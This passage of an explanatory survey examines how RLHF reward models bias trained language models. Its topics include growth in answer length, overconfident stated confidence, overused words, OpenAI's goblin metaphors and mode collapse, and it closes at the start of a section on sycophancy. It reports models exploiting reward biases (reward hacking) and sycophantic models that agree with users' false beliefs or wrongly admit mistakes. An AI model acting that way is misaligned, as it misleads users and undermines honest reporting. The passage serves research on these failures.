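On WebGPT, the target was 156 tokens, and average length rose from 100 to 118. AI judges preferred these answers to the SFT model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained with the learned reward. This result can't be explained simply by the judges liking long answers, because when Singhal and colleagues took the longest of eight answers from the SFT model, those answers averaged 141 tokens but were preferred only 48% of the time.

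The length reward is simple enough to compare with the tilt formula. At the standard penalty weight of 0.04, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of a 156-token answer relative to a 100-token one by about 7,900, so its average length should be close to the target. In the actual run, average length moved about a third of the way to the target. The formula would have correctly predicted the direction of the change but greatly overestimated its size.

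Changing the preference data gives the most direct evidence that the learned reward caused the growth. Singhal and colleagues balanced the Stack Exchange comparisons so that longer answers no longer won more often. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.55 to −0.09, and the policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than before training. On the conversation data, balancing barely changed the reward model's correlation with length, and answers still grew to 82 tokens. A reward for harmlessness, which correlated negatively with length, produced no growth. So PPO doesn't lengthen answers by itself, contrary to what some earlier work had suggested.

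In a 2026 experiment, Liu and colleagues made a similar replacement with a newer policy, and the corrected reward removed about four-fifths of the growth in length. Again, the starting model already wrote long answers, and the experiment tested the direction of the effect but not its size.

### Stated confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models favor stated confidence by adding a high confidence score to one copy of an answer and a low score to another. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high score, even when the answer was bad. To correct this, the researchers trained a reward model further on such copies, teaching it to prefer high confidence on the better answer in each original preference pair and low confidence on the worse one.

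They then ran PPO with the original and the corrected reward models, using the same starting model and prompts. A quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for a confidence score. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. For Llama 3 8B, calibration error on everyday-knowledge questions was 0.22 with the original reward and 0.12 with the corrected one, while accuracy was about 77% in both runs. When the models answered without written reasoning, both Llama and Mistral 7B had lower calibration error on all six tests with the corrected reward.

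After training with the original reward, the policy's confidence scores were almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones on science questions. A right answer scored higher than a wrong one about 50% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 61% both before training and after training with the corrected reward. We would expect this if the policy had learned to state high confidence whatever the question.

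Comparisons with the starting model are less consistent because it was already overconfident. Leng and colleagues say ordinary PPO worsens calibration, but in their Llama results calibration often improved. The prompts in that run never asked for a confidence score, so the reward's bias toward high scores had little opportunity to affect training. When the prompts did ask for one, training with the same reward raised calibration error on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 0.46 to 0.55.

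Their other correction leaves the reward model unchanged. It removes the confidence score from an answer, calculates the reward r of what is left, and then adds

2 × (r − running average reward) × (confidence − 0.5)

with confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer that scores 0.5 above the average gains 0.5 for stating full confidence and loses 0.5 for stating none, and for an answer 0.5 below the average the signs reverse. On the everyday-knowledge questions, this cut the error to 0.05. In principle, the known size of this bonus would allow a quantitative prediction, but Leng and colleagues tested only whether calibration improved.

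A bias can also stay hidden until another change to the reward exposes it, as the length penalty did in the 2026 experiment by Lamparth and colleagues. They call this reward bias substitution, in which suppressing one rewarded feature redirects optimisation towards others that correlate with it. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions held steady, so a multiple-choice benchmark alone would not have shown the damage to open-ended answers. Testing the corrected reward on a fixed set of answers can also fail to show it, because the trained policy writes different answers from those in the test.

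## What do released models show?

Experiments with planted biases include a control run, but outsiders can't retrain a commercial model with a different reward to see which behaviors disappear. They usually compare the model with an earlier checkpoint or with human writing, then try to infer which part of training caused the difference. Developers can examine the reward, but they rarely publish what they find.

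### Ranking a chat model's tokens in its base model

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to find where a chat model differs from its base model. The chat model first writes an answer, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, the researchers give the base model the same prompt and preceding text, and check how it ranks the chat model's token. They call the position unshifted if that token also ranks first in the base model, marginal if it ranks second or third, and shifted if it ranks lower.

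For Llama 2 7B and its chat version, 77.7% of positions across 1,000 prompts were unshifted, 14.5% were marginal and 7.8% were shifted. The shifted tokens were mostly related to style and safety, such as "Thank", "However", "sorry", "Remember" and the "1" that opens a numbered list. In an answer about dogs, nearly all the tokens in the name "Chihuahua" and in the breed's weight and length were at unshifted positions. Lin and colleagues concluded that the later training stages mainly teach a model the style of an assistant, and that its knowledge comes from pretraining.

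A small share of shifted tokens can change the answer a lot. In a 300-token answer, 7.8% is about 23 tokens. Each of these ranks fourth or lower in the base model's predictions, so its probability there can't be above 25%, and the base model would write that exact answer less than once in 70 trillion attempts. The token rule also leads us to expect the shifts to be uneven. In the earlier example, the reward for lists changed the opening word and the decision to start a list, but later tokens kept their reference probabilities.

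The differences shrank as the answer went on. Soon after the fifth token, the chat model's choices ranked in the base model's top five on average, and near the end the base model gave them probabilities close to one. By then the base model was continuing text the chat model had written, and an answer that opens with "Thank you for asking!" is easy to continue in the same style. The test therefore understates how different the answers would be if each model wrote its own from the start.

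Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024), in *NUDGING*, ran the same test on larger models and found that disagreements occur mostly where the base model gives its top token a low probability. On school mathematics problems, when the top token of Llama 2 70B had a probability below 10%, the chat version chose a different token more than 90% of the time. Positions where the top token had a probability below 50% made up 11% of the text but over 80% of the shifted positions. A reward would produce this pattern, because the same tilt changes the probabilities more when the leading tokens are close than when one dominates. Fei and colleagues instead suggest that base models give low probabilities at these points because they haven't been trained on assistant-style answers.

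They also tested the effect of these few tokens by inserting them into the 70B base model's answers. A chat model a tenth the size supplied a word whenever the base model gave no next word a high probability, which affected about 10% of tokens. The base model's average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 34% to 58%, compared with 57% for the 70B chat model.

### The same pattern without a reward model

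Lin and colleagues' results show that such shifts don't require a reward. Two of the three chat models they examined, Vicuna and Mistral Instruct, had gone through SFT but not RLHF, yet they had similarly few shifted positions to the third and often shifted the same tokens, including "However" and "cannot".

*The Imitation Game* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) applied the rank test separately to SFT and to reinforcement learning. Both started from models that could already follow instructions and reason, and both used problems that the researchers had built from programming puzzles, with ordinary mathematics added in some runs. *ADEPT* (2025) applied the test to continued pretraining, where a model only learns to predict more text and receives no reward.

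| Training between the two checkpoints | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT and RLHF (Llama 2 7B Chat) | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| SFT on reasoning problems | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |
| Continued pretraining | 75.6% | 18.8% | 5.6% |

Continued pretraining and RLHF give similar figures, so we can't infer from the shares alone what kind of training a model received. In mathematics, a second subject area, continued pretraining left 85.5% of positions unshifted, so the result also depends on the text.

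The reinforcement learning in the table uses a standard reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for an incorrect one. It is not RLHF, since it has no learned reward model that could reward a polite opening or a numbered list. The words that shifted after this training included "count", "sum" and "operation". After SFT they included "requested", "allowed" and "algorithm", which echo the wording of the training examples. Zhang, Liao and colleagues take this difference as evidence that reinforcement learning makes more targeted changes.

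The difference in training data is probably part of the reason. During reinforcement learning the policy learns from its own answers, which are already probable, while SFT pushes it towards text that another model wrote. The reinforcement learning also had a fairly weak effect. In one plotted run, the average reward rose from 0.61 to 0.81. If we read this as the share of correct answers, the odds of a correct answer rose by a factor of 2.7, the same as a tilt of strength k = 1 would produce. The run's β was 0.001, or k = 1,000, so training stopped very far from the optimum.

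A high unshifted share could reflect a coarse test, since a position counts as unshifted even if its token's probability rises from 51% to 99%. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) avoids this by comparing the two models' full token distributions at each position, again for reinforcement learning with checkable answers. On competition mathematics, more than 83% of positions were almost unchanged after one training method and more than 98% after another. The method with the 83% figure has no KL penalty, so the penalty doesn't explain why most positions barely change.

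### Which words a Llama model overuses

Token ranks show where two models differ, but they are poor at finding words that appear only a few dozen times per million. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) counted words instead. They had Llama 3.2 3B Base and its Instruct version continue the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020, before chatbots were common. Each model generated a little over two million words.

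| Word | Base, per million words | Instruct, per million words |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| generalizability | 2.4 | 78.5 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 |

"Nuanced" became about 84 times as common, rising from 0.6 to 51.4 per million. That multiple is very uncertain because 0.6 per million is only about one occurrence in a text of this size, but the rise is far too large to be chance. Juzek and Ward found 814 words that the Instruct model used significantly more than the base model did. The Instruct model also used all but one of them significantly more than the human authors did in the real second halves. These words included 28 of 32 that earlier research had identified as typical of language models.

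"Radar" is on the list because several of the abstracts were about radar, and the Instruct model stayed on topic while the base model did not. Following instructions better can therefore raise a word's frequency even if nobody prefers the word, and an automatic count can't distinguish this effect from preference.

Juzek and Ward think the most plausible cause of the overuse is DPO, the method used for Llama's preference training. The Instruct model also went through SFT, tool-use training and safety training, but they argue that none of these is known to cause the overuse. Their data can't confirm that DPO is the cause, because it includes no checkpoint from between SFT and DPO. If the example answers used for SFT were already full of "nuanced" and "underscore", the comparison would have looked the same. They note that OLMo and Falcon models would now be good candidates for repeating the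 study.

### Whether raters prefer those words

If preference training caused the overuse, raters should favour texts that contain these words. To test this, Juzek and Ward had Llama write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from the same keywords. They discarded versions with the best-known "AI words", such as "delve", which readers might recognise. They scored each remaining version by adding up, for each of its words, how much more often the Instruct model used that word than the base model did. They then chose 30 pairs of nearly equal length in which one version scored much higher than the other.

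They recruited 400 participants, mostly in Africa, because technology companies often hire annotators from the Global South. Participants chose the high-scoring version over the low-scoring one 52.4% of the time. With 4,039 ratings, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, according to a chi-square test.

That test treats every rating as independent, although each participant rated up to 20 pairs and each pair received about 135 ratings. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and between pairs. It gives the same 52.4%, but they report whether this figure differs significantly from zero rather than from 50%, which would mean no preference. The standard error works out at about 1.6 percentage points, so the figure is only 1.5 standard errors above 50%. The evidence that raters prefer these words is therefore weaker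 than that first test suggests.

Pairs with "nuanced", the word with the largest rise in Llama's output, gave the opposite result. Participants chose the high-scoring version 54.5% of the time when it didn't contain the word and only 46.6% when it did, so they seem, if anything, to have disliked it. Juzek and Ward, who hadn't planned this comparison and say that it needs more data, suggest that some participants may have recognised the word as a sign of AI writing.

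These results exclude 187 of the 400 participants, of whom 158 failed attention checks, 18 answered too quickly to have read the texts, and 11 rated too few pairs. Such exclusions are common in online experiments and usually remove noise. Here they may also have removed part of the effect, because one of Juzek and Ward's explanations is that hurried annotators skim unfamiliar text and treat certain words as a sign of quality. A developer that filters its annotators less strictly would keep those judgements in its preference data.

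A preference of this size could account for a modest rise in many words at once, but the largest increases would need another cause as well, such as stronger preferences among the real annotators or a contribution from SFT. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 52.4% preference corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.1. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of a high-scoring abstract, relative to a low-scoring one, by 2.6. A factor of 84, the rise seen for "nuanced" alone, would require a β of about 0.02.

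### "Not X, but Y" in Mandarin

When a developer releases a checkpoint from each training stage, researchers can track a habit, or a loss of diversity, from one stage to the next. *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) does this for the Mandarin construction *bushi X, ershi Y* ("not X, but Y"), whose English equivalent is one of the most familiar signs of chatbot writing.

They first collected 5,285 answers to Chinese prompts from recent versions of GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini, GLM and Qwen. These commercial models used the construction 2.4 to 8.7 times per 10,000 Chinese characters, compared with 0.9 times in human texts. The human rate is based on only 38 occurrences, and the human texts weren't answers to the same prompts.

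The construction is often useful, for instance to correct a misunderstanding, so Peng and colleagues also examined whether the context called for it. They classed 52.8% of 307 uses by the models as correct but unnecessary, either because nothing had suggested X or because the answer had already ruled it out. Only 1.3% were wrong. In the human texts, a third of 33 uses were unnecessary. An AI model assigned the labels, and the researchers checked the ones for the models' answers. Two people with linguistics training agreed on 77 of 100 cases, so the category is somewhat subjective.

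Some reward models favour the construction. Peng and colleagues scored the original answers against versions with the order reversed to "Y, not X". Leaving out ties, three of five open reward models scored the original higher in 68% to 77% of the unnecessary uses. The rates were similar among pairs that another AI model had rated equal in quality. A fourth reward model had a weaker preference for the original, and the fifth favoured the reversed order. Two AI judges compared versions with and without the rejected alternative. They preferred the versions that kept it, and their preference was no stronger where the context called for it.

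Yet the construction is rare in most of the open checkpoints that Peng and colleagues tested. Across 12 checkpoints with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the rate ranged from 0 to 1.4 per 10,000 Chinese characters, and ten were below 0.5, about half the human rate. But only two of the 12 had gone through preference training. The others were base and SFT models, so their low rates are little evidence of how a reward affects the construction.

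The two preference-trained models, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, are more informative because their SFT checkpoints are also available. From SFT to DPO, the rate rose by 0.15 per 10,000 characters of all kinds in Tülu 3 and by 0.12 in OLMo 2. From the base model to SFT, it rose less, by 0.02 and 0.08 respectively. Three other model families also used the construction more after SFT, which involves no reward. However, the OLMo 2 rise from base to SFT becomes a fall when answers that hit the length limit are excluded, and a few very repetitive answers account for much of the rate in another family.

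The two models' preference data gives little sign of a cause. In Tülu 3's data, 86 preferred answers and 75 rejected ones contained the construction, out of about 272,000 pairs. For OLMo 2, the counts were 253 and 200 out of about 377,000. The difference disappeared after Peng and colleagues adjusted for length and the share of Chinese text. The odds ratios were 0.95 and 1.04, where 1 means no preference, but the margins of error are wide enough to include a clear preference for or against the construction.

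We know that several reward models score this construction highly and that commercial models overuse it, but we don't know whether the high scores cause the overuse. The commercial models are newer than the open checkpoints, and their developers don't publish the training data. Peng and colleagues recommend testing for a causal link with an experiment like those that planted formatting biases. Researchers would start from one SFT checkpoint, edit only the preference pairs that contain the construction, and repeat the training several times.

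In English, how much models overuse "not X, but Y" seems to depend on the kind of text. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) compared three Claude models with human writing in seven genres. The models used the construction and its close variants about twice as often as human authors in speeches, but only a fifth as often in informal answers to questions. Neither result would remain significant after a correction for testing seven genres, and most of the human speeches were at least a century old. Boggia attributes the overuse mainly to promotional web text and RLHF, but acknowledges that this is an inference because the study includes no base models.

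### OpenAI's goblins

Developers can go further because they have the reward scores. OpenAI has described the GPT-4o update that it rolled back for flattery, and a smaller case in which it traced a habit to a particular reward. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), its models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and the use of "gremlin" by 52%, which OpenAI didn't find especially alarming at the time.

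The rise was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI noticed that the mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy". This setting gave the model a system prompt, which is text with instructions that comes before the conversation. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so they averaged about 78 times as many mentions per response as other responses.

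The system prompt alone could explain much of that ratio. It instructed the model to be playful, to "undercut pretension" and to enjoy the strangeness of the world, and a model never rewarded for mentioning goblins might still mention them more often under those instructions. Users who choose a nerdy personality may also ask about fantasy games more often than other users. The prompt can't explain a rise during training while the prompt stays the same, or a rise in responses that don't use it.

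OpenAI then used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward originally designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, as it was higher for the outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited.

Bias may account for only part of this reward gap. Outputs with goblins are probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. If so, "goblin" could have spread as "Certainly" did in the earlier example, because it tends to appear alongside something rewarded. OpenAI, however, concluded that it had unknowingly given especially high rewards to metaphors with creatures. Replacing the goblin in finished outputs with a creature-free metaphor and scoring them again would show how much of the gap came from the creature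 itself.

OpenAI applied this reward only to training examples with the Nerdy prompt, but during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. Under the ideal tilt, a reward on one set of prompts leaves the best policy for other prompts unchanged, so this spread must come from the way the network learns. A fixed adjustment to a token's logit would have almost exactly this effect, because it multiplies the probability of a rare word by nearly the same factor in every context. The result suggests that the model learned to say "goblin" more often in general, not only when a user wants whimsy, though it doesn't prove that the network learned such an adjustment.

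Training later models on earlier models' outputs may have spread the habit further. OpenAI describes a loop in which a reward for playful style makes a word such as "goblin" more common, some of the resulting outputs become SFT examples, and the next model learns the word from them before any reward is applied. The next model can therefore start with the habit even if the reward has been removed. Suppose one round of training raises the word's frequency by 175%, a factor of 2.75. If the next model starts at that higher frequency and training raises it by the same factor, the word ends up 7.6 times as common as it was originally. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as overused, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

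OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of training data. Retiring the personality reduced mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking, but we would expect that whatever the reward had done, because two-thirds of the mentions had been in Nerdy responses. GPT-5.5 is a better test of whether the habit had become part of the model, because it never had the Nerdy personality. It still mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress these mentions.

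The case is strong evidence that rewarding one style can change a released model's vocabulary elsewhere, because OpenAI observed both the scores and the rise during training. But we can't tell how much each cause contributed to the rise. OpenAI doesn't say how much higher the creature outputs scored, how many datasets it audited or how strongly it penalised divergence from the reference model, so readers can't compare the rise with the tilt formula. It also doesn't report a training run that removed only the Nerdy reward, or one that kept the reward but removed the creatures from the SFT data. Outsiders can't run these tests because OpenAI hasn't released the reward model or the checkpoints.

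## Why does the distribution narrow even under an unbiased reward?

The training objective can concentrate probability on a few answers even when the reward reflects raters' preferences exactly. A model asked for a joke about coffee may then tell the same one nearly every time, although many people prefer others. Researchers call this mode collapse (a mode is a peak of a distribution). It is a separate problem from a biased reward, like the one that favoured goblins, which makes the wrong features more common.

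### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, consider a reward model that represents raters' preferences perfectly. Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and the reference model writes A four times as often as B. At β = 1, the tilt formula multiplies the two sets of odds:

(70 / 30) × (80 / 20) = 9.3

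The policy therefore produces A about 90% of the time. It would match the raters' 70% only if the reference model produced both answers equally often. The table shows how often the policy produces A for other starting points and penalties.

| Reference model's share of A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 37% | 58% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |
| 80% | 90% | 96% | 99.995% |

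At β = 1, the reference model skews the result toward the answer it already favors, which may not be the one most raters prefer. At β = 0.1, the reference model has little influence, but the tuned model almost never produces answer B, which 30% of raters prefer. No single β gives 70% in all three rows.

Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which minority preferences practically disappear. They focus on reference models that already give one answer nearly all the probability, and show that replacing the KL divergence with other measures from the same mathematical family doesn't help. Stopping training early reduces the distortion, but the policy is still moving towards a distorted target.

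To see whether this happens in practice, Xiao and colleagues sampled two answers to each prompt and compared the answers' probabilities under a Llama 2 7B reference model. One answer usually had nearly all of the pair's combined probability, whereas the reward model's preferences were much more even. However, these are probabilities of exact texts, so a longer answer is far less probable even if it recommends the same drink. Xiao and colleagues suspect that differences in length explain this imbalance. How often a model recommends tea depends on the total probability of all the answers that recommend it, and we can infer little about that total from these pairs.

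### Matching the raters' proportions

Their remedy, preference matching, replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, which measures how spread out the policy is:

maximise: average reward − Σ policy(y) × log policy(y)

The derivation of the tilt applies here too, with β = 1 and a reference model that gives every answer the same probability. The best policy gives each answer y a probability of exp(r(y)), rescaled so that the total is one, and in the example A has a probability of 70%. Xiao and colleagues prove that no other penalty based on the policy's probabilities produces this policy for every reward, apart from versions with extra terms that don't affect the optimum.

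The method produces gibberish when used directly, because nonsensical answers far outnumber sensible ones. Even if the reward model scored every nonsensical answer 20 points below every sensible one, each nonsensical answer would still have about one 500-millionth of the weight of a sensible one, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 ten-token sequences. With OPT-1.3B, a small language model, the method gave a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 for ordinary RLHF. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so lower values mean more predictable text.

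A conditional version therefore uses the entropy bonus only where the reference probability is above a threshold, and keeps the KL penalty elsewhere. Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers and measured the divergence between the policy's relative probabilities and the reward model's preferences. For Llama 2 7B at β = 1, the divergence was 2.23 with ordinary RLHF and 1.57 with the conditional version, so the match improved but was still far from exact.

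Answers also grew from an average of 108 tokens to 254. The highest average in any run was 256, presumably the length limit. If most answers reach that limit, the differences in length that made pairs lopsided largely disappear, so part of the improvement may have come from length alone. The measured entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, although the bonus is meant to raise it. These values are too small to be totals for whole answers, so they are probably per-token averages, and the longer answers may still have had more total entropy.

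### When one answer is correct

Xiao and colleagues want the policy's proportions to match the raters' only on prompts where the answer depends on opinion or taste. Suppose A is correct, B is wrong, and 30% of raters choose B by mistake. A policy that matched the raters would give the wrong answer 30% of the time, while the ordinary objective at β = 0.1 would almost never give it. The reward gap is 0.85 whether the 30% have different tastes or have made a mistake, so someone has to specify separately which prompts call for matching.

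Even on matters of taste, the most popular suggestion may serve a person well if they ask for only one. Matching the distribution of human preferences matters more when someone collects many answers, for example to simulate a survey. Xiao and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models often gave the dominant opinion a probability above 99%.

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models told to choose uniformly among several options picked the same one in more than 94% of calls, even though they could describe the distribution correctly. For some prompts, the leading option's logit exceeded its rival's by more than 14, which corresponds to odds of over a million to one. Doubling the temperature would still leave odds of about 1,100 to one. Asking the model to state the proportions instead of sampling from them can avoid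 this problem.

### Collapse as the intended result

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that even perfect training would often produce mode collapse, which researchers often attribute to poor exploration or imperfect optimisation. At β = 0.001, which the paper describes as a common setting, a reward difference of 0.1 makes one answer more than 10^43 times as likely as another that started with the same probability. When rewards are equal, a correct but unusual solution never becomes more likely relative to an equally correct common one.

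Some developers reverse the KL divergence, measuring it from the reference model to the policy, because they expect this to preserve variety. GX-Chen and colleagues show that reversing the penalty changes the shape of the optimal distribution, but that distribution still tends to concentrate probability under such settings.

In one experiment, Qwen2.5 3B was trained to produce a random integer, either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. The training was repeated at several values of β, and all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one of the two numbers. Most settled on 1, which the starting model was more likely to produce.

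The optimum doesn't fully explain this result, because both numbers earn the same reward and should keep their starting ratio. The formula allows a collapse onto 1 only if the starting model already wrote 1 almost every time, and it doesn't allow a collapse onto 2. The rich-get-richer effect of gradient updates is a more likely cause. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a related argument, that maximising average reward itself creates the pressure to collapse and a KL penalty only opposes it. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the outcome's current probability, so that rare successes count for more.

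GX-Chen and colleagues instead change the reward of every answer that scores above a chosen threshold. They take the answer z that is most probable under the reference model among the good ones, and give each good answer y the reward

r(z) + β × [log reference(z) − log reference(y)]

In the tilt formula, the added term cancels the answer's reference probability, so all good answers become equally likely. With this term, many runs produced 1 and 2 about equally often and still used the correct format.

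On everyday chat prompts, where the reward came from a learned reward model, ordinary training raised the diversity of word sequences from 0.41 to 0.51 but lowered the diversity of meaning from 0.22 to 0.19. With the new reward, the diversity of word sequences was higher still, but the diversity of meaning was again 0.19.

### A preference for familiar text

Raters may also prefer text that is predictable. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias, and connect it to psychological findings that people like familiar things more and judge easily processed statements to be truer. They use the reference model's log-probability as a measure of familiarity, and split the reward into two parts:

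r(y) = true quality(y) + a × log reference(y)

The constant a is the strength of the preference. Putting this reward into the tilt formula gives a policy proportional to

reference(y)^(1 + a/β) × exp(true quality(y) / β)

For equally good answers, the last factor is the same, so their relative probabilities depend only on the reference probabilities, which the policy raises to a power greater than one. This sharpens the distribution much as a lower temperature does, but for whole answers instead of single tokens. Suppose three equally good jokes have reference shares of 60%, 30% and 10%. If a equals β, the exponent is 2 and the shares become 78%, 20% and 2%. If a were 0, the shares wouldn't change.

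A reward model that reproduces this preference is accurate about raters but biased as a measure of quality.

To look for the preference, Zhang, Yu and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate correctness and helpfulness separately. The answer with the higher average log-probability per token tended to be rated more helpful, and the fitted value of a was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model supplied the probabilities. Moving from one standard deviation below average to one above raised an answer's chance of winning by 17 to 19 percentage points.

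They also checked 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets, and the preferred answer was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. These comparisons didn't control for correctness, and GPT-4 rated the answers in one dataset. Even in HelpSteer, equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may also be more probable, so some of the preference for probable answers may be deserved.

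The fitted values need to be divided by the answer's length in tokens before they go into the formula for the policy, because they apply to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer. If the three jokes have 100 tokens each, a value of 0.57 becomes 0.0057. At β = 0.1, the exponent is 1.06, and the most common joke goes from 60% to 61%. Using 0.57 directly would give an exponent of 6.7 and a share of 99%. The measured preference could therefore cause severe collapse in one-word answers, if it is equally strong there, but only mild sharpening in long ones unless β is very small.

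The paper tests a prompt that asks for several answers with their probabilities, such as five jokes about coffee. In creative writing, this made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one answer at a time. Much of the variety therefore remains after training, even if the model rarely shows it when asked for a single joke.

### Where diversity is lost

Because SFT uses no reward, measuring diversity after each training stage helps show why it falls. Zhang, Yu and colleagues had each version of Tülu 3 70B continue poems and measured semantic diversity, which is one minus the average similarity between numerical representations of the answers' meanings. Diversity was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. SFT caused the larger absolute drop, but each stage roughly halved diversity.

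*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B on 15 tasks, with 16 answers to each prompt. Two versions, Think and Instruct, went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table gives the change in semantic diversity at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

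| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Think's SFT examples came from only two other models, which Karouzos and colleagues suggest explains its large early loss of diversity. Instruct's SFT started from the Think SFT checkpoint but used more varied sources, and it recovered some of that diversity. They also suggest that DPO removed little from Think because little was left, but this can't be the whole explanation, because DPO also removed a smaller share of the diversity that remained, about 11% for Think compared with 37% for Instruct. The preference data also differed, and Instruct's included additional pairs judged by GPT models.

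The RL-Zero result doesn't show that rewards are harmless to diversity. In creative writing, these models kept nearly all of the base model's diversity, but their stories beat its stories only about half the time, so training had barely changed them. On school mathematics, where the reward did apply, reinforcement learning lowered Instruct's diversity by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's. None of these rewards came from a learned reward model, and Think and Instruct had no KL penalty at this stage, so the table is weak evidence about classic RLHF.

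Whether diversity falls depends on how it is measured. The Vendi score estimates the effective number of different answers, so 16 identical answers score 1 and 16 unrelated ones score 16. It fell from about 3.4 for the base model to 1.8 for the final models. But vocabulary diversity, measured as the number of distinct word sequences relative to the number expected from random draws, stayed stable or rose. In Think's stories it rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so the model used more varied wording to tell more similar stories. Karouzos and colleagues also used a classifier to judge whether answers contradicted each other. On contested topics, Think's answers still contradicted each other on balance after training, while Instruct's didn't.

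*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measures the branching factor, which is the effective number of plausible next tokens. The paper calculates it by averaging the entropy per token over an answer and taking the exponential. Over ten tokens, a branching factor of 2 corresponds to about 1,000 equally likely continuations, and a factor of 6 to about 60 million. After the later training stages, models had branching factors two to five times lower than their base models, and at the start of an answer the factor could drop from 12 to 1.2. Giving a base model a short opening in the style of a chat model also reduced the factor. Some of the narrowing may therefore come from learning a few standard openings, which either SFT or a reward could teach.

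### How much to blame the reward

Diversity may fall only because the model makes fewer mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues repeated their measurements using only correct answers. They found that 83% of the fall in diversity remained on a test of following precise instructions, but only 38% remained on a set of programming problems. In creative writing, which has no single correct answer, an AI judge preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, even though those models' stories were more alike.

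Narrowing isn't inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) compares models' answers with a target distribution and finds that some models are too diverse on some datasets. Narrowing would help a model that gives several different answers to a question with one correct answer.

SFT can also narrow the distribution without a reward directly causing it. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes research that traced one stock pattern, a character called Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in an open model's post-training data. But if the example answers come from a model that has already undergone preference training, SFT can pass on narrowness originally caused by a reward, as it apparently did with the goblins. The two models that supplied Think's examples had both undergone reinforcement learning.

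Narrowing during DPO is better evidence that the preference data is at fault, but it could also reflect better answers, a weak KL penalty or a bias toward familiar text. Researchers could isolate the effect of this bias by training two policies from the same SFT checkpoint with the same β. One would train on ordinary preference pairs, and the other on pairs of equal quality in which the more familiar answer wins only half the time.

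## How far does reward bias explain sycophancy?

Sycophancy means endorsing a user's stated or implied belief when it is false or unsupported. The usual explanation is that raters favour answers that agree with the user, the reward model learns this preference, and optimisation then makes agreement more common. If this is the main cause, models should be much less sycophantic before preference training than after it.

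### Do raters favour agreement?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. A user's tentative suggestion of a wrong answer cut accuracy by up to 27%, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when the user doubted its answer. All five had learned from human feedback, so the researchers checked whether human feedback data favors responses that agree with the user.

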